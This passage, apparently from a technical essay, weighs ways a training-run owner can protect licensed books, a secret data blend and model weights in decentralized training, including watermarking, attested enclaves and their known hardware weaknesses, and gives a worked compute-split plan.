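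Planted documents have a drawback for a run owner that ordinary web publishers don't face, because the owner's model also trains on them. A customer who asks it about Argentine desserts might be told about the Heritage Pie from a planted document. Contributors in a data-parallel run also hold weights trained on everyone's marks. If one of them leaked those weights, the rival's model might show every contributor's mark, and the owner couldn't tell who leaked them.

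Tracing also happens after the leak. It can help the owner enforce a contract and may discourage a vetted contributor from copying data, but it can't get the text back or identify the person behind an anonymous account. It is even less useful for protecting a recipe, because a contributor can remember that a blend was 15% code and share that number without passing on a marked file, and a rival can use it without leaving evidence of its source.

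### What attested hardware could hide

An attested enclave could let a contributor's machine train on text that its owner can't read. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that sends anonymous providers an encrypted virtual machine. A key server unlocks it only after the processor provides signed evidence of the software it has started, and the machine must repeat a similar check about every 72 minutes. This is meant to hide training data, weights and intermediate results from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's version also encrypts data travelling to the graphics card and between cards. But on an Nvidia H100, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found unencrypted information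 about commands and timing differences that could reveal the sizes of some memory transfers. The machine's owner can also attack the hardware physically. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a signing key from an Intel server, and could then run work without protection while passing both Intel's and Nvidia's checks. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that users must trust whoever houses the hardware to prevent them. Some networks now verify a machine's location or approve individual processors, which makes enclaves more useful for vetted data centres than for anonymous contributors at home.

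### A worked choice for web text, licensed books and a secret blend

Suppose an owner plans to train a model like Covenant-72B on 1 trillion tokens of public web text, 40 billion tokens of licensed books and a secret annealing blend of 15 billion tokens. The book licence lets contractors handle the text but forbids giving it to anyone else. The owner has four machines with eight B200 processors each.

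The web text can go to an open data-parallel network. Contributors will learn the architecture and optimizer settings, which matters little if the design is conventional. They can also copy the owner's selection of web pages. An owner with a valuable filtering method should therefore treat the filtered text as private, even though each page is public.

The owner should keep the books at home and train on them there after the web phase ends. If the owner mixes in 25% web text to limit forgetting, the book phase takes about 53 billion tokens. The annealing blend adds 15 billion, bringing the total to 68 billion, or about 6.4% of all the training. At 850 million tokens a day per machine, the four machines would need about 20 days. This plan uses half the share of compute that keeping eight layers at home would take, and contributors never receive activations from the books.

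The main risk is that the model learns less from the books when it sees them late in training. The owner can check by training two small models on the same text, one with the books spread throughout and one with them near the end. If spreading them out works much better, the home machines could join the main phase as a peer and train on the books there. The owner would have to accept a small, unmeasured risk that other peers could recover text from the updates, and should ask the publisher whether the licence allows it. If the home machines aren't available, a cloud provider working as a contractor is a better choice for the books than a pool of strangers with marked copies.

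If the owner also wants to hide the weights, it can divide the web phase by layer. It would keep eight layers and the output matrix on its own machines, then assemble the whole model there to train on the books and the annealing blend. Those machines would do 13% of the work on the web text, which would raise their share of all the training to about 18%. The owner could use Pluralis's compression for the web phase even if the compression reveals the tokens, because contributors would learn only which public pages the owner chose.
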